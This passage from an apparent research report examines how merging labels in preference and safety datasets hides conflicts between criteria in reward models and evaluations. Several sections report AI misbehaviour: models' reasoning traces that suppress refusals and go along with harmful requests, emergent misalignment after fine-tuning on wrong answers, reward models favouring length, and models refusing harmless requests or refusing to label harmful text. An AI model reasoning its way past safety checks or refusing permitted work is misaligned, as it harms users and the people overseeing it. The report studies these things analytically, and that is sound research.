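A single score can also preserve a preference that everyone shares, even when they disagree about other things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider users who have different goals but all strongly dislike unsafe behaviour. They prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model ranks every safe action sequence above every unsafe one. They also prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model's whole ranking matches that group's. They tested both results on simulated robots, with one group contributing ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe behaviour higher, but it overrated whatever the largest group wanted.

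Agreement is a weaker safeguard when one network has to score many different responses. A response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. *AllotNet* (2026), which models judgments about humanitarian aid, warns that Borda count can put a dominated option first, but this is wrong if "dominated" means that everyone prefers the same alternative. However, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this guarantee can fail for reward models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model has to use the same weights for every comparison, and the weights that fit most of the data may reverse a unanimous preference. The proof does not show how common this is.

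Criteria that agree in the training data may also conflict later. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They combined the two scores into one hidden reward, weighting truthfulness at 25% and instruction-following at 75%, and trained reward models only on which response won. They varied how closely the two scores were correlated in training. The last column below covers pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

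| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by nearly seven points on conflicting pairs but hardly at all on similar pairs. When the two qualities almost always occur together, the winning responses give little evidence of how much each one matters. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary conditions. A developer who merges two criteria because they nearly always agree may therefore notice no problem until a user asks a question on which they conflict.

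### When the prompt reveals the criterion

A reward model can sometimes infer the missing criterion from the type of prompt. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained models on Anthropic's original labels, the models learned to score responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness and responses to provocative ones by harmlessness. The researchers had to relabel half the data before they could study a hidden criterion. Their 25% figure therefore describes a deliberately difficult mixture and isn't the error rate of a model trained on the original dataset.

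*MiCRo* builds this idea into the reward model. It fits several Bradley-Terry models at once and weights them according to the prompt. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to robot behaviour, with four scoring components weighted according to the behaviour it is judging. It had the best average result in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. Neither approach needs anyone to record the criterion.

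Both work only if the input contains a clue about which criterion applies. A question about how two painters should divide their pay doesn't reveal whether the annotator believes in equality or desert, because people apply both principles to the same question. The clue can also mislead. A reward model that has learned to judge ordinary-looking requests by helpfulness may do the same with a harmful request disguised as an ordinary one.

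### The missing test of finer labels

None of these experiments measures what a reward model loses when its labels are merged. To do that, researchers would have to keep the prompts, responses and choices the same and vary only how finely the labels divide the criteria. No published study seems to do this.

The closest test of merging is probably in *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a user's writing style with 41 labels, such as "formal", "concise" and "vivid". The system generates ten product reviews and picks the one whose style is closest to the user's earlier writing. The full set of labels worked better than sets of five or ten, but the smaller sets may also have covered fewer aspects of style, so the difference can't be attributed to merging alone. The system also doesn't learn from comparisons. Even with all 41 labels, its benefit was small in one of the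 two main tests, where it scored 0.316 for overlap with the user's real reviews, compared with 0.314 for a model given no information about the user.

A direct test would train three reward models on the same comparisons. One would receive a specific label for each comparison, such as "privacy" or "violence", another would receive only "harmlessness", and the third would receive no label. The results of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that the training data should also include the same types of prompt judged by different criteria, and that the test set should include pairs on which those criteria conflict. Otherwise the three models could easily score similarly even if the first had learned something useful from the specific labels.

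## Several ratings averaged into one preference

In some preference datasets, annotators or an AI model rate each response on several qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. But reward models usually learn from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so anyone who combines these datasets with others has to use the ratings to pick a single winner. The conversion rule determines which quality prevails when two conflict, and the resulting pair doesn't show that they conflicted.

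### How UltraFeedback picks a winner

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, using 17 language models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Truthfulness meant agreeing with the prompt and with real-world facts, while honesty meant admitting uncertainty. To train a reward model, the researchers averaged the four scores and preferred the response with the higher average.

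Suppose two responses receive these scores.

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

P wins, and the stored preference does not record that P was much less truthful than Q. A developer who knows only that P won can conclude that it scored higher on at least one quality, but not which one or how many. Q would win if truthfulness counted for 31% of the average instead of 25% and the other three qualities shared the rest equally.

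The average also depends on how the designers divide up the qualities, because a quality split into more ratings gets extra weight. Instruction-following and helpfulness overlap, since a response that ignores the request seldom helps. If the designers had treated them as one quality, P would have averaged 3.67 and Q 4.0.

Cui and colleagues kept one more piece of information when they trained their own reward model, UltraRM. They added a margin m, based on the gap between the two averages, to the usual penalty:

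penalty = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The model therefore has to separate two responses by more when their averages are further apart. But the margin doesn't show which qualities produced the gap. A response scoring 4 on everything beats one scoring 3, 4, 4 and 4 by 0.25, the same margin by which P beats Q. Only the choice of P over Q sacrifices truthfulness.

Rating the qualities separately is still better than asking for one overall score. When Cui and colleagues replaced the averages with a single overall score from GPT-4, the reward model's accuracy on four sets of human preferences fell from 71.0% to 69.9%. Most of the drop came from WebGPT, the set of answers to factual questions, where accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. Averaging four scores may cancel some of the random error in each. But GPT-4 also saw all four responses together when it rated the separate qualities and only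 one at a time when it gave the overall score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate ratings.

Many developers use a smaller, "binarized" version of the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes this version as pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt, labeled as chosen, with a random one of the other three, labeled as rejected. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 of these pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models scored the chosen response higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model trained to judge safety did so in only 45.2%. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between helpfulness and safety that the single label hides. However, GPT-4 never rated safety as a separate quality, so averaging can't be the only cause. Many of the prompts also probably don't raise a safety question,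 and the safety model's choice means little on those.

### Why HelpSteer needs a different rule

HelpSteer has human ratings from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. UltraFeedback's rule doesn't suit these ratings, because a longer or more complex answer isn't necessarily better. Suppose two responses to a question have the following ratings.

| Quality | Short answer | Long answer |
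|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 |

The long answer wins 3.0 to 2.6 when all five ratings are averaged, but the short answer wins 3.5 to 3.0 when only helpfulness and correctness are. The two tie on helpfulness alone, and a developer might drop the pair from the data. Two pools could therefore both include "HelpSteer" and store opposite preferences for the same pair, so anyone reusing the converted data needs to know the rule used to combine the ratings as well as the dataset's name.

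### How a pool's size sets the weights

RLHFlow, an open framework for training models on preferences, combines eight datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) used this pool and listed its contents, which total 796,391 comparisons.

| Source | Comparisons | Share | Basis for the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 43% | GPT-4's ratings |
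| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20% | Solutions to reasoning tasks |
| Anthropic, helpful part | 115,396 | 14% | Which reply a worker found more helpful |
| SHP | 93,301 | 12% | Reactions of Reddit users |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 5% | Human ratings |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3% | Safety and helpfulness |
| Capybara and Orca | 21,737 | 3% | GPT-4's judgments of dialogues |

Ye and colleagues don't state how HelpSteer's ratings became choices. They left the ratings out of training to imitate the usual situation, in which a developer doesn't have any. Their method for correcting a reward model's biases needed separate scores, so they had GPT-4o rate responses for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. HelpSteer's ratings would have covered only a small part of the pool, but the example shows how a later user can have to recreate the kind of information that a conversion removed.

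Ordinary training counts every comparison equally, so a source with more pairs has more influence. Suppose the safer response is less helpful for one type of request, and this type makes up the same share of PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators choose the safer response, and Anthropic's helpful part, where they choose the more helpful one. Anthropic's part is over four times as large, so annotators would have chosen the safer response in only 19% of these comparisons.

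UltraFeedback's share of the pool depends heavily on how its ratings were converted into pairs. Each prompt has four responses, which make six possible pairs, or 383,802 across all prompts. The pool contains 340,025 of them, and the missing 11% are probably ties. The binarized version keeps only one pair per prompt, about 61,100 for training. Using that version instead would cut UltraFeedback's share from 43% to 12% and raise PKU-SafeRLHF's from 3% to 5%, without changing any ratings.

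A dataset's size matters most when several datasets contain similar prompts judged by different criteria. It matters less when the criterion can be inferred from the prompt, as it could be if dangerous requests appeared almost only in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Testing whether reward models still represent separate qualities

A reward model produces one score, but its internal representation of a response may contain more information. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called MRMBench. The researchers kept each reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict a response's rating on one quality from the model's representation. If the classifier succeeds, the representation contains information about that quality. The labels for harmlessness came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and those for the other five qualities came from HelpSteer.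 The test was possible only because both datasets had kept their separate ratings.

One of the reward models was FsfairX, built on Llama 3 8B. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists FsfairX's training data as Preference 700K, which combines eight sources and appears to be a version of the RLHFlow pool. The table compares FsfairX with a baseline built on the same language model. The comparison uses the harder version of MRMBench, which has three levels for each quality.

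| Quality | Baseline | FsfairX | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 72.2% | 81.4% | 9.2 |
| Helpfulness | 62.4% | 67.7% | 5.3 |
| Correctness | 42.4% | 44.9% | 2.5 |
| Coherence | 68.1% | 69.0% | 0.9 |
| Complexity | 55.1% | 58.4% | 3.3 |
| Verbosity | 54.2% | 62.9% | 8.7 |

Harmlessness improved the most, even though safety data is a small part of the pool. This supports the idea that a small source can have a large effect when its prompts are distinctive. Correctness was hard to recover, even though it matters in far more of the pool. Verbosity improved almost as much as harmlessness, which fits the common finding that reward models learn to favour long answers.

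Training on a pool with no safety data may make a reward model's representation less useful for detecting harm. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, SHP, the helpful part of Anthropic's data and a set of summaries. On the easier test, which only asks whether a response is harmful, its representation gave 54.5% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a baseline built on Llama 2 13B Chat. Part of this gap must have another cause, because the chat model already had safety training and UltraRM started from a version without it.

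Huo and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six qualities. They suggest that the training data covers some of them poorly, or that current training methods don't balance several at once well. High accuracy on the easier complexity test is little evidence that a model represents complexity, because most responses in that test have the same label. Five different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on it, probably because the classifier gave almost every response that label.

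The researchers also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chatbot. For every quality, reward models with higher MRMBench accuracy tended to produce chatbots that did better on that quality, with correlations above 0.8. But more data could have improved all the qualities together, so these correlations don't show that representing a specific quality, such as truthfulness, improves that quality in the chatbot. A reward model can also represent a quality but give it little weight in the final score, so it might represent P's lower truthfulness accurately and still rank P first.

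### Different meanings of "truthfulness"

Keeping the four ratings would preserve the conflict between P and Q, but each rating can also combine several ideas. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

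Most people who asked for it simply wanted facts or accuracy. Those who explained further had different standards in mind:

- Some wanted the model to present all sides and let users decide.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group wanted claims that had gone through scientific review or fact-checking.
- Others wanted unpopular views, without "political correctness" or censorship.

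If someone asks whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs, one response might report what most economists in a recent survey believed, and another might give equal space to studies on each side. A person who trusts expert consensus could rate the first as more truthful, while a person who wants to hear all sides could prefer the second. UltraFeedback's definition of truthfulness refers to real-world knowledge, but it doesn't clearly settle which response should score higher. Averaging many people's truthfulness scores would hide this disagreement, which is much like the one between equality and desert.

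People also disagreed about whether they wanted certain qualities. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. Others gave conditional answers, such as wanting no rude language unless the user asks for it. A single rating for "human-likeness" could measure how human a response sounds, but a developer would still have to decide whether a high rating is good.

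Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture these differences. Their evidence shows that the differences exist, but not how common each meaning of truthfulness is, because they didn't count the meanings separately. The answers averaged only 40 words, and someone who asked for "facts" may also have wanted sources but not mentioned them. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49), about as much as in the audit of Anthropic's data.

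The researchers also checked 50 conversations between survey participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the participant chose the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a choice is a poor substitute for a truthfulness rating, since people who want accurate answers can still fail to spot the inaccurate one.

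### The case for a single score

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, provides the best evidence that one score can work well. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the models with the standard Bradley-Terry formula. Their main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model they tested, which was almost nine times as large.

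In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than one trained on just the small starting set, so pooling alone did not produce this result. The researchers improved the data in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what qualities a good response should have, and how to judge the pair. People then checked a portion of the pairs, using search engines and other tools. Guided by the human-checked examples, language models labelled more pairs, concentrating on cases like those the current reward model got wrong.

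The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human checking. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on the human-checked data. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or their best current reward model. This left 26 million pairs for the main models.

An experiment on the human checking suggests that stating the criterion helps. The table shows the average benchmark score after people checked similar sets of pairs in each of three ways.

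| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new checking (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the written description of the pair | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The description raised the score by 0.7 points, and the tools raised it by another 2.1. These are single results, and the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the benefit of the description alone is uncertain. Still, Skywork-Reward-V2 is a weaker argument for discarding criteria than it first appears, because its developers wrote a criterion for each pair in the first stage and used it to improve the label before training on the winner alone. Averaging a fixed list of ratings involves no such case-by-case judgment.

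Liu and colleagues concede that people's preferences often conflict, that a single reward model "may not fully capture this complexity", and that their annotation rules promote consistency but may miss minority preferences. The filter could make this worse, because if most annotators favour one kind of answer, the human-checked reward model will learn to favour it, and the filter will tend to discard pairs in which someone sincerely chose the other. In an experimental version of the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers put discarded pairs back with their labels reversed, which raised the average score to 88.6. Many of the original labels were probably mistakes, but the researchers didn't check the discarded pairs thoroughly, and they warn that some of the reversed labels may not represent most people's views.

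The benchmarks mostly favor the kind of agreement that this filter produces. Each one tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the response the benchmark counts as better.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Score of the main 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 96.4 |
| RewardBench v2 | Harder versions of similar skills | 84.1 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by users of a chatbot-comparison site | 77.3 |
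| PPE Correctness | Answers with a verifiable solution | 83.4 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Small factual errors and resistance to style | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness on difficult questions | 80.0 |

Maths, code and factual questions usually have a right answer, so a single score suits them. RMB is stronger evidence for the counterargument because it reports helpfulness and harmlessness separately. On its harder test, where the preferred response must beat several others, the model scored 82.3 on helpfulness and 82.8 on harmlessness. One score can evidently work well for both criteria when the prompt makes clear which one matters. The model's lowest result was on PPE Preference, which uses ordinary people's votes. Some of those voters must have disagreed about similar responses, and a single score can't match both sides.

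## What merged categories hide in evaluation scores

Merging categories makes the test easier, so a model's score can rise even though the model has learned nothing. It also averages results across everything in the merged category, so a score can stay the same while the model's behaviour changes a lot.

### How merging makes a test easier

Suppose a classifier assigns fine labels and someone merges them before marking the answers. Then

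coarse accuracy = fine accuracy + share of items with the wrong fine label but the right coarse label

The last term can't be negative, so merging never lowers accuracy and usually raises it.

Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, measured how much merging raises scores on a safety task. They collected 1,018 reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, in which four open models went along at least partly with harmful requests. Each of the 56,931 sentences has one of 16 labels for its role in the trace, such as "refusal suppression" (overriding the need to refuse) or "domain knowledge" (supplying harmful technical details). The researchers then merged the labels in three stages:

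- Six labels: disabling safety, enabling compliance, executing harm, concealing harm, safety-preserving and neutral.
- Three labels: harmful, safety-preserving and neutral.
- Two labels: harmful and safe.

They tested three kinds of detector that use the models' internal representations. The table gives macro F1, which averages F1 across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Each range shows the spread of scores across the four models.

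| Detector | 16 labels | 2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (a weighted sum of the internal numbers) | 0.46–0.50 | Above 0.85 |
| Difference of means (compares average representations) | 0.30–0.42 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Recursive feature machine (a more flexible method) | 0.25–0.38 | 0.70–0.80 |

The paper shows the scores for six and three labels only as points on a chart, but they follow the same trend.

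Merging labels also raises the score of a detector that ignores the text and labels every sentence "domain knowledge", the most common label. Based on the paper's label counts, its scores on the whole dataset would be as follows.

| | 16 labels | 6 labels | 3 labels | 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Macro F1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Merging the 16 behaviours into two labels raises the macro F1 of a constant answer by 0.37, about as much as it raises that of the linear probes. The probes have clearly learned something, since they beat the constant answer by roughly 0.45 at both levels. But someone who saw only their two-label score of 0.85 could easily assume that they recognise the 16 behaviours almost as well.

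The 16-label scores also make the detectors look worse than they are. Refusal suppression accounts for only 296 sentences but counts as much towards the score as domain knowledge, which accounts for 22,310. The probes picked the right label for 62–67% of sentences, and the right label was among their top five about 97% of the time. Some of their errors may be mistakes in the labels, because people labelled only 691 sentences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset. When categories are merged, mislabelling between them no longer counts as an error, so some of the rise in scores is legitimate. Models can also learn the 16 labels. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.64 after training on them, compared with 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested without that training, all of which are now old.

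Two labels may be enough to detect harmful reasoning, but they are less useful to a developer who wants to interrupt a model before it produces dangerous instructions. Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before each reasoning trace began to carry out the harmful task. In about 25% of traces from one DeepSeek model, those sentences included a step that disabled safety or justified helping, compared with 16% for OpenThinker. With two labels, such a step and the instructions that follow it are both "harmful", so this difference between the models disappears.

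### Opposite changes that cancel

Training a model on a narrow set of wrong answers can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect by training three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with incorrect answers. They then trained the same models on the correct answers, which reduced the harm. At each stage, they gave the models the MFQ-2, the questionnaire that measures equality and proportionality separately, and presented each statement ten times.

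Vaugrante and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. When asked about each value directly, the original model favoured both equality and proportionality. A score of −0.5 matches that position, a positive score leans the other way, and zero means no preference. The table gives the results for the full-size model, with standard deviations in brackets. Each score averages 60 answers, from six statements asked ten times each. Vaugrante and colleagues don't combine the two scores, so the last column was calculated for this report.

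| Full-size GPT-4.1 | Equality | Proportionality | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.23 (0.20) | −0.34 (0.18) | −0.055 |
| After wrong answers | −0.33 (0.33) | 0.24 (0.05) | −0.045 |
| After correct answers | 0.06 (0.31) | −0.49 (0.05) | −0.215 |

If the conversion was linear, the model's average agreement with the equality statements rose from about 2.1 to 4.3 on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 5. Its agreement with the proportionality statements fell from about 4.4 to 2.0. A merged fairness score would have stayed at about 3.2.

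The model's scores on care, loyalty, authority and purity also changed sign after training on the wrong answers. If equality and proportionality had been merged into fairness, fairness would have looked like the only foundation that the harmful training didn't affect. The merged score then moves by 0.17 after training on the correct answers, so an analyst might conclude that only the second round of training affected the model's views on fairness.

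This example comes from the only one of the six misaligned models in which the two changes almost cancelled out. Three of the six were trained on insecure code. In another model, equality moved by −0.34 and proportionality by 0.18, so the average would have hidden part of the change. Vaugrante and colleagues also warn that some of the questionnaire's statements are ambiguous. When they asked the full-size model directly which side it favoured, it moved away from both equality and proportionality. Since all six questionnaire scores changed sign, training on wrong answers may have taught the model to reverse its earlier responses. The example is still good evidence that averaging can hide changes in scores, though it is weak evidence that misaligned models become more egalitarian.

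Opposite changes can also cancel out within a single score. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), language models judged whether the writers of personal dilemmas had acted wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 blamed the writer in 42.7% of a set of Reddit dilemmas when it worked in English and 44.8% when it worked in Chinese. The rates differ by about two points, but 15.6% of the individual verdicts changed, some towards blame and some away from it.

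Li and colleagues deal with this by averaging the sizes of the changes and ignoring their direction. For GPT-4.1's equality and proportionality scores, this gives an average change of 0.57 instead of 0.01. Evaluators can use this method only if the separate scores still exist.

### Safer overall but worse in every category

Simpson's paradox can make a merged score favour the wrong model. The table shows how many unsafe replies two hypothetical models gave in user conversations under the merged label "hate speech and discrimination".

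| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Discrimination | 30 of 100 (30%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Merged label | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 229 of 1,000 (22.9%) |

Model X does worse than Model Y on both harms but looks three times as safe overall. This is because its users mostly raised hate speech, which both models handle well, while Model Y's users mostly raised discrimination, which both handle badly. If each model's users had raised the two harms equally often, Model X would have given unsafe replies 17.5% of the time and Model Y 14.5%.

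The overall rate depends on each category's share. If the shares are the same for both models, a model that is worse in every category must be worse overall. The paradox therefore can't arise when both models answer the same fixed set of prompts and the evaluator counts every answer.

Evaluators often leave some answers out of their scores. In the *HarmThoughts* experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no usable label for 34% of sentences when its prompt included examples. Such failures often happened because models refused to process harmful text. Gemini's score therefore covers 37,099 sentences, while GPT-4o's covers 56,301. If the missing sentences came mostly from particular categories, the two scores describe different mixtures of categories. Comparisons based on live traffic, or on red-teamers who adapt their attacks to each model, have the same problem.

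The overall rate is still the right figure for some questions. A company that wants to know how many unsafe replies its users received should count them all. But to compare the models themselves, it has to use the same category weights for both, which it can't do if the data records only the merged label.

### What a single fairness score can't answer

Several recent studies have measured moral foundations in language models, but they treat fairness differently.

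In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenarios and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The study covers six foundations, but the sixth is liberty, and fairness remains a single category. The models generally judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Newer and more capable models differed more from the human average.

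Kirgis interprets this pattern as a liberal slant. For fairness, that interpretation depends on whether the scenarios test equality or proportionality, the principle that people should get what they deserve. One scenario describes a student copying a classmate's exam answers, which is closer to a violation of proportionality than of equality. In the survey behind the MFQ-2, people who cared more about proportionality tended to place themselves further right. A model's severe condemnation of cheating might reflect a concern for merit, equal treatment or simply honesty, and the fairness score can't distinguish these or show whether newer models have become more egalitarian.

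Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, searched the internal representations of 14 models for directions that correspond to five moral foundations. To find the direction for fairness, for example, they compared a model's average representation of about 200 fairness scenarios with its average for contrasting scenarios. They then added each direction to the model's representation while the model answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell almost in proportion to the amount added, which is strong evidence that the directions influence answers.

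The fairness result is harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues averaged the equality and proportionality statements. If adding the fairness direction raised the average by 0.2 points, both scores might have risen by 0.2, or one might have risen by 0.6 while the other fell by 0.2. They also expanded the same scenarios Kirgis used, so a direction found partly from stories about cheating may have been tested on statements about equal incomes.

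Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent morality along several separate dimensions, not just as degrees of harm. Their study can't show whether equality and desert are two of those dimensions, although they acknowledge in a footnote that recent versions of the theory separate them. They could have tested this, because the MFQ-2 and the Reddit corpus they also used both separate equality from desert.

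Li and colleagues kept the two separate. They used 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and had five language models rate each dilemma on six foundations. They then used a regression to estimate how much weight each of nine judging models gave each foundation. The table shows how much the weights changed, on average, when the researchers translated the dilemma but the model still reasoned in English.

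| Foundation | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Proportionality | 0.069 | 0.074 |

On the Reddit dilemmas, translation changed the weight on equality considerably more than the weight on proportionality. On the Chinese dilemmas, the two changes were almost the same size, so a single fairness category might have hidden little, but finding that out required measuring both.

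Two cases show the difference more clearly. In one, an online forum moderator deleted every controversial thread. The English verdict condemned this as censorship, while the Chinese one accepted it as keeping order, and the equality rating rose from −2 in English to 2 in Chinese. In the other, a woman told her parents about her brother's secret child. The English verdict blamed her and the Chinese one didn't, and the proportionality rating rose from 0 to 2. If equality and proportionality were merged into one fairness label, both cases would look like a greater concern for fairness in Chinese. Li and colleagues picked these cases because the changes were large, so they aren't typical.

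Separate ratings are useful only if they are reliable, and these are not very reliable. On 40 cases, chosen partly because they were difficult, the rank correlation between human ratings and the models' combined rating was 0.65 for care but only 0.13 for proportionality and −0.27 for equality, though most ratings were within one point of each other. With six foundations, researchers can ask whether equality and proportionality behave differently, but they need more reliable ratings to answer with confidence.

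Li and colleagues also split authority into family and institutional authority, because the Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones about workplaces and public life. The split improved predictions of English verdicts only slightly, raising AUC from 0.764 to 0.768. But it showed that GPT-OSS, unlike the other models, tended to give more forgiving verdicts when family authority was at stake. So a small gain in AUC is weak evidence that a distinction doesn't matter.

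### When a general harm signal may be enough

If models represented all harms in the same way, merging harm categories would lose little. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested whether they do, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 11 harm categories, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that were similar except for their intent. One prompt, for example, is a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor space, and its counterpart replaces the cannabis with tomatoes.

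Subtracting a model's average representation of the harmless prompts from its average for the harmful ones gives a direction v for the category. Doing the same with pairs from all the categories gives a general harm direction g. The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

residual = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

where ĝ is g scaled to length one. The residual is whatever distinguishes a category from harm in general. It might be only the topic, such as drugs or money, or it might also include a sense of harm specific to that category. To find out, the researchers added the residual to the model's representation of a harmless instruction and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm.

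| Effect on judgments of harm | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller increase | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or close to none | Malware; economic harm; fraud; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The three models ranked the categories in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. For the five categories in the last row, the general direction seems to contain most of the harm signal this test can detect. This is the best evidence here that coarse categories can be enough, at least for a filter that only decides whether a request is harmful.

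Measuring only a model's judgments of harm can mislead evaluators about which categories affect its refusals more. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases.

Park and colleagues studied small, older models and a single taxonomy, and they didn't test merged labels directly. Their strongest category itself combines racial hate, religious intolerance, gender-based violence, cyberbullying and terrorism, so the result doesn't show which of these produced the effect. A label with a weak residual can still be useful, since a company may need to respond differently to fraud and malware.

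## Ways to pool data and keep the distinctions

Developers can pool datasets without deleting the fine labels. They can write a crosswalk that records how the categories correspond, store the fine labels and compute coarse ones when needed, train one model on fine and coarse labels together, or relabel everything under a new scheme. The first two take little work, but they cannot add a distinction that annotators never recorded. A model trained on both kinds of label can infer some of the missing distinctions from other labels, while relabelling supplies them by having someone read the texts again.

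### Crosswalks that record the kind of match

A crosswalk that only pairs each category with its nearest counterpart doesn't show how good the match is. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue of AI risks, which links its entries to other catalogues. The entry for hallucination, in which a model invents facts, links to "confabulation" in a framework from the US standards agency NIST and to "overreliance" in a list from the software security group OWASP. Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, but overreliance means that people trust a model too much. The entry lists both under "Related Risks". Anyone who read both links as equivalences would put invented facts and misplaced trust in the same category.

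W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for describing thesauri and other category systems, avoids this problem by defining five relations between categories in different schemes.

| Relation | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | Interchangeable for a wide range of uses | "Hate speech" in two datasets whose annotators applied the same definition in the same way |
| closeMatch | Interchangeable for some uses | "Non-violent crime" in AILuminate and in Llama Guard 3 |
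| broadMatch | The second category is broader | Hate speech, and GuardZoo's "Hate Speech, Discrimination, & Harassment" |
| narrowMatch | The second category is narrower | The same pair in reverse order |
| relatedMatch | Associated, but neither contains the other | Hallucination and overreliance |

If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software can infer that A exactly matches C. W3C didn't extend this rule to close matches, to avoid "compound errors". Suppose a team records "hateful" as close to "abusive", and "abusive" as close to "toxic". Chaining the two matches would make "hateful" equivalent to "toxic", and where "toxic" means vulgar language, a comment that is only vulgar could be labeled hate speech.

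The standard also helps catch mistakes, because it doesn't allow two categories to be both an exact match and a broader, narrower or related one. If one colleague records "insult" as equal to "harassment" and another records it as narrower, a program can report the contradiction before anyone pools the data. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* describes another use for the relations, letting a program merge categories only when they match exactly, and warns that choosing the relation is often difficult.

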